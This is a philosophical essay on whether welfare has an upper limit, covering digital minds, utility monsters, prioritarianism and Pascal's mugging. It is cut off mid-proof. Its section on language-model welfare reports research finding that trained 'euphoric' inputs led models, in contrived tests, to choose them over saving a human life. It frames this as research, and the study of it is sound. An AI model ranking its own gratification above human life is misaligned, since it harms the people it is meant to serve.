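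Income has only a small effect on happiness. Median happiness differs by about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, or 1.2 points for each doubling of income. At that rate, someone at 70 points on $250,000 a year would need about $5 trillion a year to reach 100. Surveys that compare people by income are therefore poorly suited to finding an upper limit on happiness, because income raises happiness far too little to bring anyone close to one.

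Even if the plateau had been real for everyone, it would have shown only that people with more money were no happier than people with $75,000, not that they couldn't be happier. In the 2010 data, a headache mattered more than three times as much as a fourfold difference in income, so curing a rich person's headache would presumably still have helped. Happiness did level off at the 15th percentile of happiness, but this was near the midpoint of the scale, far below what most people reported. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that the remaining misery was the kind that money can't relieve, such as bereavement or depression.

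A plateau in reported happiness would be better evidence of a limit on welfare if it appeared well below the top of the survey scale and at the same level whatever people gained, whether money, company, better health or a euphoric drug. Even then, researchers would have to rule out that people were raising their standard for each score as their welfare improved.

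## Could other minds pass the human limit?

The ceilings considered so far are those of people and rats. A larger or differently built mind might exceed them, but it would still have to obey the laws of physics.

### A finite universe

The universe is expanding faster and faster, so most of it is too far away for anyone to reach, even at the speed of light. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, put the edge of the reachable part at 14.5 billion light-years. A finite region can also store only a finite amount of information, because packing in more takes more energy, and with enough energy the region collapses into a black hole. Physicists believe that a cubic centimetre can hold at most about 10⁶⁶ bits. The Milky Way fills about 10⁶⁸ cubic centimetres, so it can hold at most about 10¹³⁴ bits. (Another bound, which takes the galaxy's energy into account, allows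 only 2.5 × 10¹⁰⁶.)

With 10¹³⁴ bits, the galaxy has at most 2 to the power of 10¹³⁴ possible states. That number has about 3 × 10¹³³ digits, but it is finite, so if every state has a finite value, one of those values is the highest. Sandberg and Manheim consider all the value that our decisions can affect, but the same reasoning covers a single mind. If a mind's welfare depends on its physical state, or on a short run of such states, then welfare has a maximum that no mind in the reachable universe can exceed.

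We don't know how high that level is. The number of possible states limits how many levels of welfare there can be, but not how far apart they are. Two states could differ in welfare by one unit or by a trillion. Even if each level is only one noticeable step above the last, a mind that used 100 bits to record its mood could have about 10³⁰ levels. Physics therefore allows a maximum too high to matter in practice.

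Some people think that one good can be so much better than another that no amount of the lesser good makes up for it. In a finite universe, this doesn't require infinite value. Suppose that A is better than any amount of B, that B is better than any amount of C, and that there can be at most M of each. Sandberg and Manheim give each C a value of 1 and each B a value of M + 1, so one B is worth more than all the Cs there could be. For A, their preprint gives M² + 1, which is too low. If M is 2, one A is then worth 5, while two Bs and two Cs are worth 2 × 3 + 2 = 8. The best bundle without an A is worth M(M + 1) + M = (M + 1)² − 1, so giving A a value of (M + 1)² works. With M = 9, one A is worth 100, while nine Bs at 10 each and nine Cs at 1 each are worth 99.

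The argument still works with the corrected values, but only for choices without risk. With M = 2, an A is worth 9 and a B is worth 3, so an agent who maximises expected value should prefer a sure B to a one-in-ten chance of an A. Someone who thinks no amount of B can match an A would take the chance. Sandberg and Manheim respond that there is a smallest probability that can matter to a decision, so the values needed are larger but still finite.

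All of this could fail if current physics is wrong, as they admit. They reply first that science usually builds on earlier theories, and that even if today's theories change, the changes need not permit infinite storage. Their second reply is that new theories have tended to tighten limits. Relativity, for example, rules out motions that Newton's laws allowed, and quantum mechanics restricts what anyone can measure. This second reply generalises from only a few cases. They make a better argument in an appendix, where they point out that several independent findings would have to be wrong together. For civilisation to go on spreading and storing information for ever, the universe's expansion would have to stop accelerating and matter would have to escape the decay that current theories predict. They still concede that any chance of error, however small, makes the expected value infinite.

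### Larger minds and different circuits

Adding neurons to a brain might raise its ceiling, as stronger currents raised the plateau in rats, but only until the mechanism that adds up the neurons' signals nears its own limit. A designer could replace that mechanism, which an experimenter with an electrode can't do. If pleasure hotspots in the brain limit each other, the designer could also connect them differently.

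A mind might also pass the human limit by having more experiences at once. If the pleasures of music and chocolate add up when someone enjoys both, a mind with a thousand streams of experience might be far better off at a given moment than any human. But if the streams have little contact with each other, it seems more natural to count them as a thousand subjects, each with an ordinary limit. The need to keep the streams in contact restricts a mind's size. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so a mind that filled it would need at least 100,000 years to send a signal from one end to the other.

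### Comparing species

Animals already differ in brain structure, and people dividing money between helping chickens and helping humans need some idea of how much each can gain. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, addresses this in its Moral Weight Project by comparing species' welfare ranges. It assumes hedonism, partly to make the problem manageable, so the comparison depends only on how intense each species' pleasures and pains can be. It then examines how much the answer could change if other things, such as friendship and knowledge, also count.

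The argument uses an imaginary man, Tortured Tim, who is in extreme physical pain but has friends, love and knowledge. Suppose pain and pleasure alone can move a person's welfare between −100 and 100, and Tim's pain puts him at −100. If his other goods can't make his life good on balance at that moment, they add less than 100. The table shows the largest range of welfare this allows, and how it grows under two more generous assumptions.

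| Assumption | Worst | Best | Range compared with hedonism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only pleasure and pain count | −100 | 100 | 1 |
| Other goods count, and Tim has them all | −100 | 200 | 1.5 |
| Torture has deprived Tim of half of them | −100 | 300 | 2 |
| There are also other bads, as weighty as the goods | −300 | 300 | 3 |

Suppose a chicken has a tenth of the human range for pleasure and pain, and none of the other goods or bads. Its welfare range is then 0.1 of a human's on hedonism and about 0.03 on the last line of the table. These figures differ by a factor of about 3, but Rethink Priorities allows for a factor of 10 to be cautious. Species' pleasures and pains could differ by any amount, so this factor does not limit how much species can differ overall.

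A commenter objects that many people would turn down a life of perfect bliss in a machine for a moderately pleasant real one, which suggests that other goods matter more than Tim's case implies. The reply is that the table already allows for this, because perfect bliss alone is worth 100, while a pleasure level of 25 with half the other goods is worth 125. This reply works if ordinary lives contain a good share of the other goods, but not if they contain only a twentieth.

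The factor of 3 is also less reliable for minds unlike ours. It is based on a judgement about how much friendship and knowledge a human can have, and a digital mind might have vastly more of both. The calculation also assumes that the best states are as far above neutral as the worst are below it, because a welfare range alone doesn't determine a ceiling. A species with twice our range might be able to suffer more than we can but have no greater capacity for happiness.

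### Does a faster mind fit more pleasure into an hour?

Electronic circuits can pass signals millions of times faster than neurons do. If someone copied a human brain into a computer and ran the copy a million times faster, it could live through many lifetimes in an afternoon. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom rely partly on this speed difference when they argue that digital minds could have superhuman welfare. They assume that what matters is how long an experience feels, rather than how long it lasts by the clock.

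Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, argues that we have no good reason to accept this. Merely believing that a pain lasted longer doesn't make it worse, so there must be something else that it is for time to feel slow. On one theory, time feels slow when our thoughts speed up compared with events around us, as drivers report after a crash. But a headache doesn't seem any worse just because the sufferer's thoughts are racing. (Racing thoughts could make it hurt more intensely, but that is a different effect.)

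On another theory, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and time feels slower when there are more frames per second. Some animals may have a faster rate than we do. People see a light that flickers more than about 60 times a second as steady, while the pied flycatcher, a small bird, can detect flicker up to 146 times a second. Mogensen objects to the seemingly obvious claim that twice as many frames of pain are twice as bad, because there could be minds whose experience is continuous, with no frames to count. If we treated each unbroken stretch of their experience as one frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for them than one second of pain.

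More frames could still matter if there are gaps between them. Suppose each frame lasts 20 milliseconds and is followed by 30 milliseconds of unconsciousness. Making frames more frequent without shortening them could at most fill the gaps, which would multiply the amount of pain by 50/20 = 2.5. In general, with frames of x milliseconds and gaps of y, the maximum factor is 1 + y/x. For a factor of a million, we would have to be conscious for only a millionth of our waking lives. Even then, the pain would be worse because it filled more clock time.

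In the best argument for felt time, a computer replays the whole life of a woman called Simone, once over 80 years and once in an hour. She has the same experiences in the same order both times and can't tell the difference, so both lives seem equally good for her. Mogensen answers that whether she can tell the difference depends on which moments we compare. Half an hour in, the fast copy is middle-aged and the slow copy is a newborn baby. If we instead match moments by how far through her life she is, we have already assumed that clock time doesn't matter. We also can't allow just any matching, because a mind that remembers almost nothing can't tell one second of constant pain from two, yet two seconds are worse.

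This weakens the argument from copies, but measuring pleasures by clock time has odd results too. It would make Simone's pleasures worth about 700,000 times less in the fast version of her life. It would also mean that someone could make her happiest afternoon far better for her by running it so slowly that it took a century. Mogensen presents his view as a challenge to find a better theory of felt time, and his argument seems to support little more than that.

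Suppose that no mind can gain more than 10 units of welfare in an hour of experience. If clock time counts, this limit applies however fast a mind runs. If felt time counts, a mind running a million times faster can gain 10 million units in an hour of clock time. Speed doesn't make the mind's best moment feel any better in either case. On theories that count knowledge or achievement as welfare, a faster mind can clearly gain more per hour of clock time, since it could learn a language in a morning.

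### Does more intense pleasure cost more?

Suppose pleasure is a physical output of the brain, so that more pleasure requires more active neurons or more filled receptors, each of which can contribute only so much. If this also holds for digital minds, their ceilings depend on their hardware. Better design might get more pleasure from each processor, but continuing to raise the ceiling would eventually require more processors and energy.

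Another view is that intensity is a quantity the mind represents. An artificial neural network processes information as long lists of numbers called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, and concepts often correspond to directions in that space. The further the activations lie in a concept's direction, the more strongly the concept is present. If emotions work like this, the intensity of joy is a distance, and multiplying it by ten takes no more hardware. Some people conclude that a mind able to edit its own network could make its joy 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as intense.

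Memory wouldn't prevent other minds from passing the human limit. Computers store large numbers in a form of scientific notation. A standard 64-bit number uses 11 bits for its exponent and can reach about 10³⁰⁸, and two more exponent bits would take it past 10¹⁰⁰⁰. But as Sandberg and Manheim note, such formats round off very large numbers, so a mind might be unable to distinguish two slightly different levels of extreme joy.

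If pleasure needs machinery, the best-off digital minds will be large and expensive. But if intensity is only a distance, editing a few numbers might be enough to make a small program feel more joy than all of humanity.

The second picture has problems, though. Most current language models rescale their activations to a standard size before each processing step. Suppose joy has strength a, and everything else in the activations has strength 1 and lies at right angles to it. After rescaling, joy has strength a/√(1 + a²), which is 0.71 when a is 1, 0.995 when a is 10 and 0.99995 when a is 100, so its effect on later steps levels off. When a is 100, everything else shrinks to 0.01, and the model loses the information about what it was joyful about.

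A designer could remove the rescaling, but it is still unclear why a larger number should mean a stronger feeling. Suppose an engineer multiplies the number for joy by a million and makes every other part of the network divide it by a million before using it. The mind would think, act and report as before. Saying that it now feels a million times more joy seems like saying that a road gets longer when we measure it in millimetres. People who think joy has no limit may answer that the engineer should let the larger number have some effects and correct only the harmful ones. But then our reason for thinking the joy is stronger would be those effects rather than the size of the number, and we would have to ask whether the effects have a limit.

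### Looking for valence in language models

Researchers have begun to look for states in language models that play the role of pleasure and displeasure, whether or not the models are conscious. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) reports that some models' stated preferences matched their behaviour fairly well. But their answers to questions about their own well-being generally changed when the researchers varied the prompt without changing its meaning.

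Later studies looked at activations. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it processed stories about characters feeling one of 171 emotions. They derived a direction for each emotion, and the main axis along which these directions differed correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.83 and 0.76 for two other models. The axis also captures degree, since activations moved along it when users said they had taken larger and more dangerous doses of a painkiller. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) likewise finds that activations reveal the intensity of pain and pleasure as well as the difference between them.

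These axes may have nothing to do with how the model itself feels. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, points out that Claude used the same directions to represent its own apparent emotions, the user's and those of fictional characters. The directions could be closer to beliefs about emotions, just as a novelist can describe agony without feeling it. If so, the end of the axis would at most be a limit on what the model can represent.

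Steering, or adding a chosen direction to a model's activations, is closer to stimulating a rat's brain, because the experimenter controls the strength. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov trained a model in a maze with rewarded and punished squares, and took one direction from each outcome. Adding the punishment direction during unrelated tasks lowered the model's confidence in its answers and caused loops of self-doubt. Williams thinks this direction may only track how well a task is going, as a calm chess player might track a game without pleasure or displeasure. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes steering at strengths of 2 and 4 in each direction, but finding a plateau would require testing many more strengths.

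In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren and colleagues showed models pairs of conversations and asked which had made them happier. They used the choices to calculate a score for each kind of conversation, from 2.30 for positive personal reflection to −1.63 for users trying to get round the model's safety rules. They also asked for ratings from 1 to 7, a scale with a fixed maximum, as in human surveys. The two measures had an average correlation of 0.47 across 42 models.

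The scores have no highest possible value, but they come from a formula that makes very large differences hard to measure:

P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here μ is an option's average score, σ is how much that score varies between choices, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the square root is 1, a difference of 1 between the average scores means that A wins 84 per cent of the time, and a difference of 3 means 99.9 per cent. With a difference of 4 or 40, A would probably win all of a thousand comparisons, so the two cases would look the same unless there were other options in between. The scores are also measured relative to the variation in the choices, much as a just noticeable difference depends on noise in the senses. Williams notes that larger models choose more coherently, so their scores could spread further apart even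 if none of their states were more intense.

Ren and colleagues also came close to searching for a maximum. They trained inputs, which they call euphorics, to be as strongly preferred as possible. Ren told Fortune (2026) that the training used only answers to the question "what do you prefer, A or B". The results included a text about warm sunlight, fresh bread and a loved one's hand, and images that look like noise to people. In contrived tests, models chose a euphoric text over saving a human life. The euphorics also raised models' ratings of their own happiness and made their replies more positive, which is some evidence that they affect more than the choice itself. But another method might find inputs that models prefer even more. An input that wins every comparison may also win because of a quirk in how the model chooses.

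A better test would strengthen the steering towards the supposed pleasure in many small steps and measure at each step how much of some other good the model gives up to keep the steering on. If the amount levelled off, the cause could be a ceiling on something like pleasure. It could also be the rescaling of activations, so researchers would have to repeat the test in a model without that rescaling.

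## Would a limit on welfare remove the problem of utility monsters?

The philosopher Robert Nozick came up with utility monsters in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism. A utility monster gains so much more welfare from resources than anyone else does that every transfer to it from other people raises total welfare. Utilitarianism then seems to require, as Nozick writes in *Constraints and Animals*, "that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw". He finds this unacceptable and thinks there are limits on what we may do to one individual for the benefit of others, regardless of the effect on the total.

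Nozick raised the case of the utility monster while discussing animals. On one view he considers, we may sacrifice an animal whenever others gain more than it loses, but we may not treat people that way. He objects that if people are utility monsters relative to animals, always gaining more from using animals than the animals lose, this view allows the sacrifice almost every time.

If welfare has an upper limit, a utility monster can't keep gaining forever. Chappell (2021) suggests in *Negative Utility Monsters* that people who try to imagine the monster picture a creature with a fairly modest limit. Sacrificing everyone to that creature would lower total welfare, so utilitarians would condemn the sacrifice too. This reply works only if the limit really is modest and there aren't many such creatures.

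### Dividing eleven units

Suppose that a human and a machine share 11 units of resources, and that a human with r units has a welfare of:

100(1 − e^(−r))

Here e is about 2.718. One unit brings the human to 63, two to 86 and three to 95, but no amount brings the human to 100.

If the machine's welfare is 100r, with no limit, each unit adds 100. The human's gain also starts at 100 per unit but falls immediately, so even the smallest share adds more welfare if it goes to the machine. Total welfare is therefore highest when the machine gets all 11 units.

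Now suppose the machine has a ceiling of 1,000, and its welfare is 1000(1 − e^(−r/10)). The total is highest when a little more would do equally well in either place. With h units for the human and m for the machine, this means that:

100e^(−h) = 100e^(−m/10)

So h = m/10, and since h + m = 11, the human gets 1 unit and the machine still gets 10.

Finally, suppose ten smaller machines replace the single one, and each has the same welfare curve as the human. All eleven beings gain equally from resources, so each gets 1 unit, and the machines together again take 10.

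| The human shares with | Human's units | Human's welfare | Machines' total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| one machine with no ceiling | 0 | 0 | 1,100 |
| one machine with a ceiling of 1,000 | 1 | 63 | 632 |
| ten machines with ceilings of 100 | 1 | 63 | 632 |

The ceiling stops a single machine from taking everything, but giving the machine a higher ceiling or adding more copies can bring the human's share as close to zero as we like. A machine with k times the human ceiling, and a curve stretched to match, leaves the human 11/(k + 1) units, as do k machines with the human curve. If k is a million, the human gets about a hundred-thousandth of a unit.

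How quickly a machine approaches its ceiling matters too. A machine whose welfare from r units is 1,000,000(1 − e^(−r/1000)) has bounded welfare, but it gains about 1,000 from its first unit and would get everything unless there were more than about 2,300 units to share. A machine with a ceiling of 1,000 and welfare of 1000(1 − e^(−r)) would get only about 6.7 of the 11 units, because by then it has nearly all the welfare it can have.

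### Routes to superhuman efficiency

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that such machines could exist. They call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. (A super-patient, by contrast, has a higher moral status than humans, so its interests count for more even when they are no stronger.) They list nine routes to superhuman efficiency. The last column of the table is about whether each route would still work if no mind could ever be better off at a moment than the best-off human.

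| Route | How it would work | Would it survive a human ceiling? |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | People can copy software as fast as they can build hardware | Yes |
| Cost of living | A digital mind may need far less than a human body does | Yes |
| Subjective speed | A mind could live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year | Yes, if felt time counts |
| Hedonic skew | A mind could spend more of its time in pleasure, without growing bored | Yes |
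| Hedonic range | A mind could feel bliss beyond anything a human brain can produce | No |
| Inexpensive preferences | A mind could want only easy things, such as that at least fourteen stars exist | Yes |
| Preference strength | A mind could want things more strongly than any human does | No |
| Objective goods | A mind could have superhuman knowledge, virtue or friendships | Only up to the ceiling |
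| Mind scale | Minds much larger or smaller than ours could be more efficient | Yes for small minds, no for large ones |

Most of these routes don't require welfare above the human level, but hedonic range does. Shulman and Bostrom argue for it from evolution. An animal can lose all its future offspring in a few seconds in a fire, but no meal or mating brings a comparable gain so quickly, so there was stronger selection for intense pain than for intense pleasure. A designer could make pleasures as strong as the worst pains. Shulman and Bostrom also consider the objection that a feeling that takes up a mind's whole attention must be the most intense possible, and reply that a larger mind might contain a greater amount of such feeling.

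They compare how quickly a mind's welfare and resource use grow with its size. If welfare grows more slowly than resource use, we get the most welfare from vast numbers of tiny minds. If it grows faster, we get the most from a few giant ones. Human-sized minds would be best only if welfare grew faster than resource use up to about our size and more slowly beyond it, which they think would be a suspicious coincidence.

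*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post written for the research firm Arb Research, objects that copying doesn't belong on the list. A billion copies may have more welfare than all humans put together, but this doesn't make any of them better at using resources. The objection is right about the definition, but copies can take as much from the human as one big machine does, as the ten machines show.

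The post also questions whether the greatest possible pleasure differs between minds, because it is hard to say what makes one individual's pleasure more intense than another's. A commenter replies that if two brains differed only in how sensitive their pain neurons were, it would seem clear which one hurt more. Even if the post is right, every mind would only have the same ceiling, as in the case of the ten machines. The post's other concern is that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it. That could still be a very good life if hedonism is true, but perhaps not if welfare depends on a balance of different goods.

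Experts seem to expect large numbers of digital minds sooner than individual minds with an enormous capacity for welfare. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people who work on digital minds, AI, forecasting and related fields, and asked them to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. Respondents estimated what share of all digital welfare would belong to minds with over 1,000 times the human capacity for welfare ten years after that. The median answer was 7.5 per cent, and the most common was zero. The median forecast was also that digital minds would together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. The sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously, so these forecasts may be too high.

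### Why other moral views are affected

Many non-utilitarians would refuse to sacrifice anyone to a utility monster, since they think people have rights that a larger total of welfare cannot override. Shulman and Bostrom argue that the problem remains for them, because ordinary principles of fairness also give digital minds strong claims. If a state paid everyone an equal basic income and digital minds could copy themselves quickly, the payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. If the state instead aimed at equal benefits, it might have to choose between a year of life for a digital mind and a day for a human. With equal voting rights, the copies would also soon have most of the votes.

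The Arb Research post argues that fairness doesn't require equal payments. Disabled people receive benefits that others don't, and few people call that unfair, so a state could pay humans more because they need more. This answers the worry about equal payments but doesn't help much if the copies keep multiplying, since even small payments to enough of them would use up the whole budget. Shulman and Bostrom think that limits on copying might be acceptable for this reason, and we would presumably limit human reproduction too if people could make a baby every few minutes from cheap materials.

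They also propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. A total utilitarian would find this about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans might find it at least 90 per cent as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds would make the world much richer. On the human curve above, this requires about 23,000 units to share, since 0.01 per cent is then 2.3 units and gives a welfare of 90. With only 11 units, the human share would give a welfare of 0.11.

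A limit on human welfare makes the compromise easier, because people already near the limit have little to gain from more resources. But the post points out that Bostrom had earlier suggested that people might find new ways to use large amounts of resources to become much better off. If they did, having 0.01 per cent might no longer be nearly as good for them as having everything.

### A monster that suffers

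An upper limit on welfare also does not rule out a utility monster that starts out in agony. Chappell imagines a negative utility monster that cannot die and suffers terribly at every moment. Resources that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of torture. If nobody yet owns the resources, Chappell thinks it is plausibly right to give them all to the monster, even though it is only one individual. If they already belong to people who would die without them, he finds taking them less obviously right but still defensible.

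Chappell uses the case to argue that Nozick's example isn't especially embarrassing for utilitarians. If one individual's agony can outweigh everyone else's interests, we can't object to Nozick's monster simply because it is one against many. He suggests that we object to the monster because it is already well off. This is the idea behind prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to gains and losses for people at lower levels of welfare (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value*, 2025).

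### Limiting how much one individual counts

A prioritarian can leave welfare unbounded and instead limit how much one individual's welfare adds to the value of the world. Stroppa (2024) defends such a view in *The Monstrous Conclusion* to avoid the conclusion that, for any population, there is a better one consisting of a single individual. If welfare has no limit, total utilitarianism implies that a world with only one sufficiently happy being would be better than a world of a hundred billion people with wonderful lives, free of pain and malice.

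The two worlds in this comparison can contain entirely different individuals, so nobody needs to lose anything. The lone being's world also has no inequality. Nozick's case could be troubling because of the harm to the victims or the gap between them and the monster, but neither can explain why this case is troubling.

Stroppa acknowledges that bounded welfare would be a simple solution, but he isn't convinced that welfare is bounded and doesn't want the theory to depend on it. He also says a bound would help on the average view, which ranks populations by their average welfare, but this seems wrong in most cases. If the maximum is 100 and a hundred billion people are at 99, the average view still ranks a world with one person at 99.5 higher.

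His own proposal, asymptotic prioritarianism, adjusts each individual's welfare w before adding up the results:

V = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

The function g always rises with welfare but gets flatter and never exceeds some limit. Stroppa doesn't choose a particular function, but one example is g(w) = 1 − e^(−w/100), which stays below 1. A person with a welfare of 70 then counts for 0.503, so two such people together outweigh any single being, however happy.

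Under this function, the human in the worked example gets about 5 units and the machine with no ceiling gets about 6. The human does far better than under the simple sum, but total welfare falls from 1,100 to about 699. If we set the limit much higher, with g(w) = 1,000,000(1 − e^(−w/1,000,000)), some populations are still better than any lone monster, but the human gets only about a thousandth of a unit. So avoiding the Monstrous Conclusion doesn't guarantee anyone a decent share.

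The view's main drawback is what Stroppa calls the Absolute Priority Condition. With the lower limit of 1, raising someone's welfare from 0 to 1 adds about 0.00995 to the value of the world. A being with a welfare of 462 already contributes more than 0.990, so benefiting it further can add less than 0.00995. Helping the worse-off person by one unit is therefore better than giving the better-off being any benefit, even a trillion units.

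Many other prioritarians face a weaker version of this problem. If g is the square root, which has no limit, one unit for someone at 0 matters more than a million units for someone above 250 billion. But a large enough benefit to the better-off being would still matter more. Stroppa calls this the Trade-off Condition and thinks prioritarians must accept it anyway. He also thinks absolute priority is a further drawback worth accepting.

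He also argues that we can't avoid the Monstrous Conclusion without something like it:

1. If the Monstrous Conclusion is false, some population is at least as good as any lone monster's world, or at any rate not worse.
2. Make everyone in that population miserable enough, and it becomes worse than some monster's world.
3. Now restore their welfare in small steps, and after each step make the monster vastly better off.
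4. The population ends up no longer worse than the monster's world, so at least one small step must matter as much as any gain to the monster, however large.

This seems right, though it requires absolute priority only at some step, while Stroppa's view applies absolute priority at every level of welfare. He thinks limiting it to some levels would require an arbitrary threshold.

The view also makes it easier for many poor lives to outweigh a few good ones. Total utilitarianism already implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that enough lives barely worth living are better than any population of excellent lives. Under the simple sum, it takes 101 lives at a welfare of 1 to outweigh one life at 100. With the lower limit, it takes only 64. Stroppa therefore suggests combining his view with others, such as the view that a life adds value only if its welfare is above some critical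 level, though these also have problems. And since g can fall without limit, the suffering monster gets even more priority. At a welfare of −1,000, each small improvement counts about 22,000 times as much as the same improvement for someone at 0.

Nojoumian's *Partial aggregation for prioritarians* also defends an upper limit on how much benefits matter, for people who reject the idea that a large enough gain to the well-off can justify any harm to the worse-off.

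### Limiting how much a group counts

Asymptotic prioritarianism limits each individual's contribution, so it can't stop humans from losing out to a larger number of machines. The ten machines with the same welfare ceiling as a human still take 10 units under it, because each has the same claim as the human. It also doesn't protect humanity from replacement. Suppose the resources that sustain one human at a welfare level of 70 could instead sustain ten digital minds at 7,000 each. With the lower limit, the human counts for 0.503 and the digital minds together count for almost 10.

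Group prioritarianism gives priority to worse-off groups rather than individuals. It adds up welfare within each group, applies a flattening function g to each group's total W, and then adds the results:

V = g(W for humans) + g(W for machines)

Suppose that g is the square root, that machines turn resources into welfare a thousand times as efficiently as humans, and that neither group's welfare has a ceiling. The division that maximizes V gives humans about 0.1 per cent of the resources. If all the resources could sustain 8 billion humans, this share would sustain about 8 million. Replacing those humans with machines would raise total welfare, but it would lower V, provided that an extinct group still counts as a group with zero welfare.

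Humans get half of the resources if the function is a logarithm, but about 97 per cent if it is g(W) = −1/W, which has an upper limit. We can't determine which function is right from the idea of priority for groups.

The table shows the human's share of the 11 units under each view, using the lower limit for asymptotic prioritarianism and the square root for group prioritarianism.

| The human shares with | Sum of welfare | Asymptotic prioritarianism | Group prioritarianism |
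|---|---|---|---|
| one machine with no ceiling | 0 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| one machine with a ceiling of 1,000 | 1 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| ten machines with ceilings of 100 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |
| a million machines with ceilings of 100 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 1.3 |

Only group prioritarianism protects the human when machines are copied. The machines' total welfare can't exceed 100 for each unit they receive, however many machines there are, so as a group they can't do better than the single machine with no ceiling.

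This protection depends on treating humans and machines as separate groups. If everyone belongs to one group, the view ranks worlds by total welfare, and if each individual is a separate group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism. Defenders can say that a division matters when it helps explain large differences in welfare, as the one between humans and machines would. But then creating a division seems enough to improve the world. Under the square root, a single group with a total welfare of 1,000 counts for 31.6. If we slightly oppress its bald members, so that they become a separate group with 499 and the others keep 500, the two groups together count for 44.7.

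To avoid this, a defender of the view can treat populations that contain different groups as incomparable. We would then have no reason to create a new group of happy machines, which may suit people who worry about replacement. But oppressing the bald members would no longer make the world worse.

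## Would a limit on welfare stop tiny chances of vast payoffs from governing choice?

A utility monster governs choices because its gains are both huge and certain. Very unlikely gains can also govern choices if they are large enough. An early example is the St Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins one ducat if this happens on the first toss, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The expected winnings are:

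½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

This sum has no limit, so a player who maximises expected winnings should pay any price for a ticket, although half of all games pay only one ducat.

In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramer proposed that money beyond 2²⁴ ducats, or about 17 million, gives its owner no extra pleasure. With that limit, games of up to 24 tosses add 12 ducats to the ticket's value and longer ones together add only 1, so the ticket is worth 13. The economist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1977 that the prizes don't have to be money. They could be open-ended experiences, such as religious or aesthetic ones, unlike anything the player has felt before. Cramer's limit on the pleasure of wealth wouldn't apply to these.

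A limit on lifetime welfare would apply to every prize that could make the player's life better. If no life can be worth more than 1,000 units, no ticket can be worth more than 1,000 to a self-interested player. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* describes a devil who offers someone with one year to live a 99.9 per cent chance of ten happy years instead, with immediate death otherwise. He then offers a hundred years at 99.9 per cent of that chance, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving to enjoy the promised years.

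If every year adds the same welfare, each trade multiplies expected welfare by almost ten. But if t more years are worth 1,000(1 − e^(−t/1000)), which never exceeds 1,000, the fourth trade is the last one worth taking. It offers a 99.6 per cent chance of ten thousand years, and the fifth would lower that chance while adding almost no welfare.

### Pascal's mugging

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines fanaticism as the view that, for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V such that getting V with probability ε, and 0 otherwise, is better than getting v for certain.

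Nick Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging" (2009) shows how someone could exploit a person who reasons this way. An unarmed stranger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day and use magic to give him extra days of happy life. Suppose Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the stranger will keep his promise, and he would give up the wallet for one extra happy day. A promise of ten quadrillion happy days is then worth ten days in expectation, so he should hand over the wallet. He could resist if larger promises made him more sceptical, so that the probability fell at least as fast as the reward grew. But if his scepticism ever stops growing, the mugger can still get the wallet by promising a large enough reward.

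A limit on lifetime welfare protects Pascal as long as the mugger promises to improve only Pascal's own life. The mugger can get around the limit by promising to create a vast number of other happy people.

### Many lives at the limit

Suppose that nobody's welfare can exceed 100. One option creates one person at this level for certain. Another has a chance of 10⁻¹² of creating 10¹⁵ such people, and otherwise creates nobody. The second option's expected value is:

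10⁻¹² × 10¹⁵ × 100 = 100,000

The gamble's expected value is a thousand times the value of the sure option. A total utilitarian who maximises expected value should therefore take the gamble, even though its chance of success is only one in a trillion. Lowering the chance makes no difference if the number of people can rise to compensate.

Wilkinson's main example has the same structure. A donor can spend $2,000 on bednets and prevent one death from malaria for certain, or she can fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that might one day support infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson deliberately spreads the value over many lives, so the example doesn't depend on whether the value of a single life is limited.

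On the average view, a limit on each person's welfare would be enough, because if no one's welfare can exceed 100, the average can't either. But on any of these views, an upper limit doesn't help when a mugger threatens to create vast suffering. Only a lower limit would restrain the fanatic's fear of that tiny risk.

### Bounding the utility function

Suppose an agent maximises expected utility, gives better outcomes higher utility, and lives in a world whose possible value has no limit. It can avoid fanaticism only if its utility function has an upper bound. To prove this, let an outcome of value 0 have utility 0.

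1. Suppose no utility exceeds M. Take any good outcome v and a probability ε below u(v)/M. Then a chance ε of V has an expected utility of εu(V), which is at most εM and so less than u(v), however large V is. Fanaticism is false for this agent.
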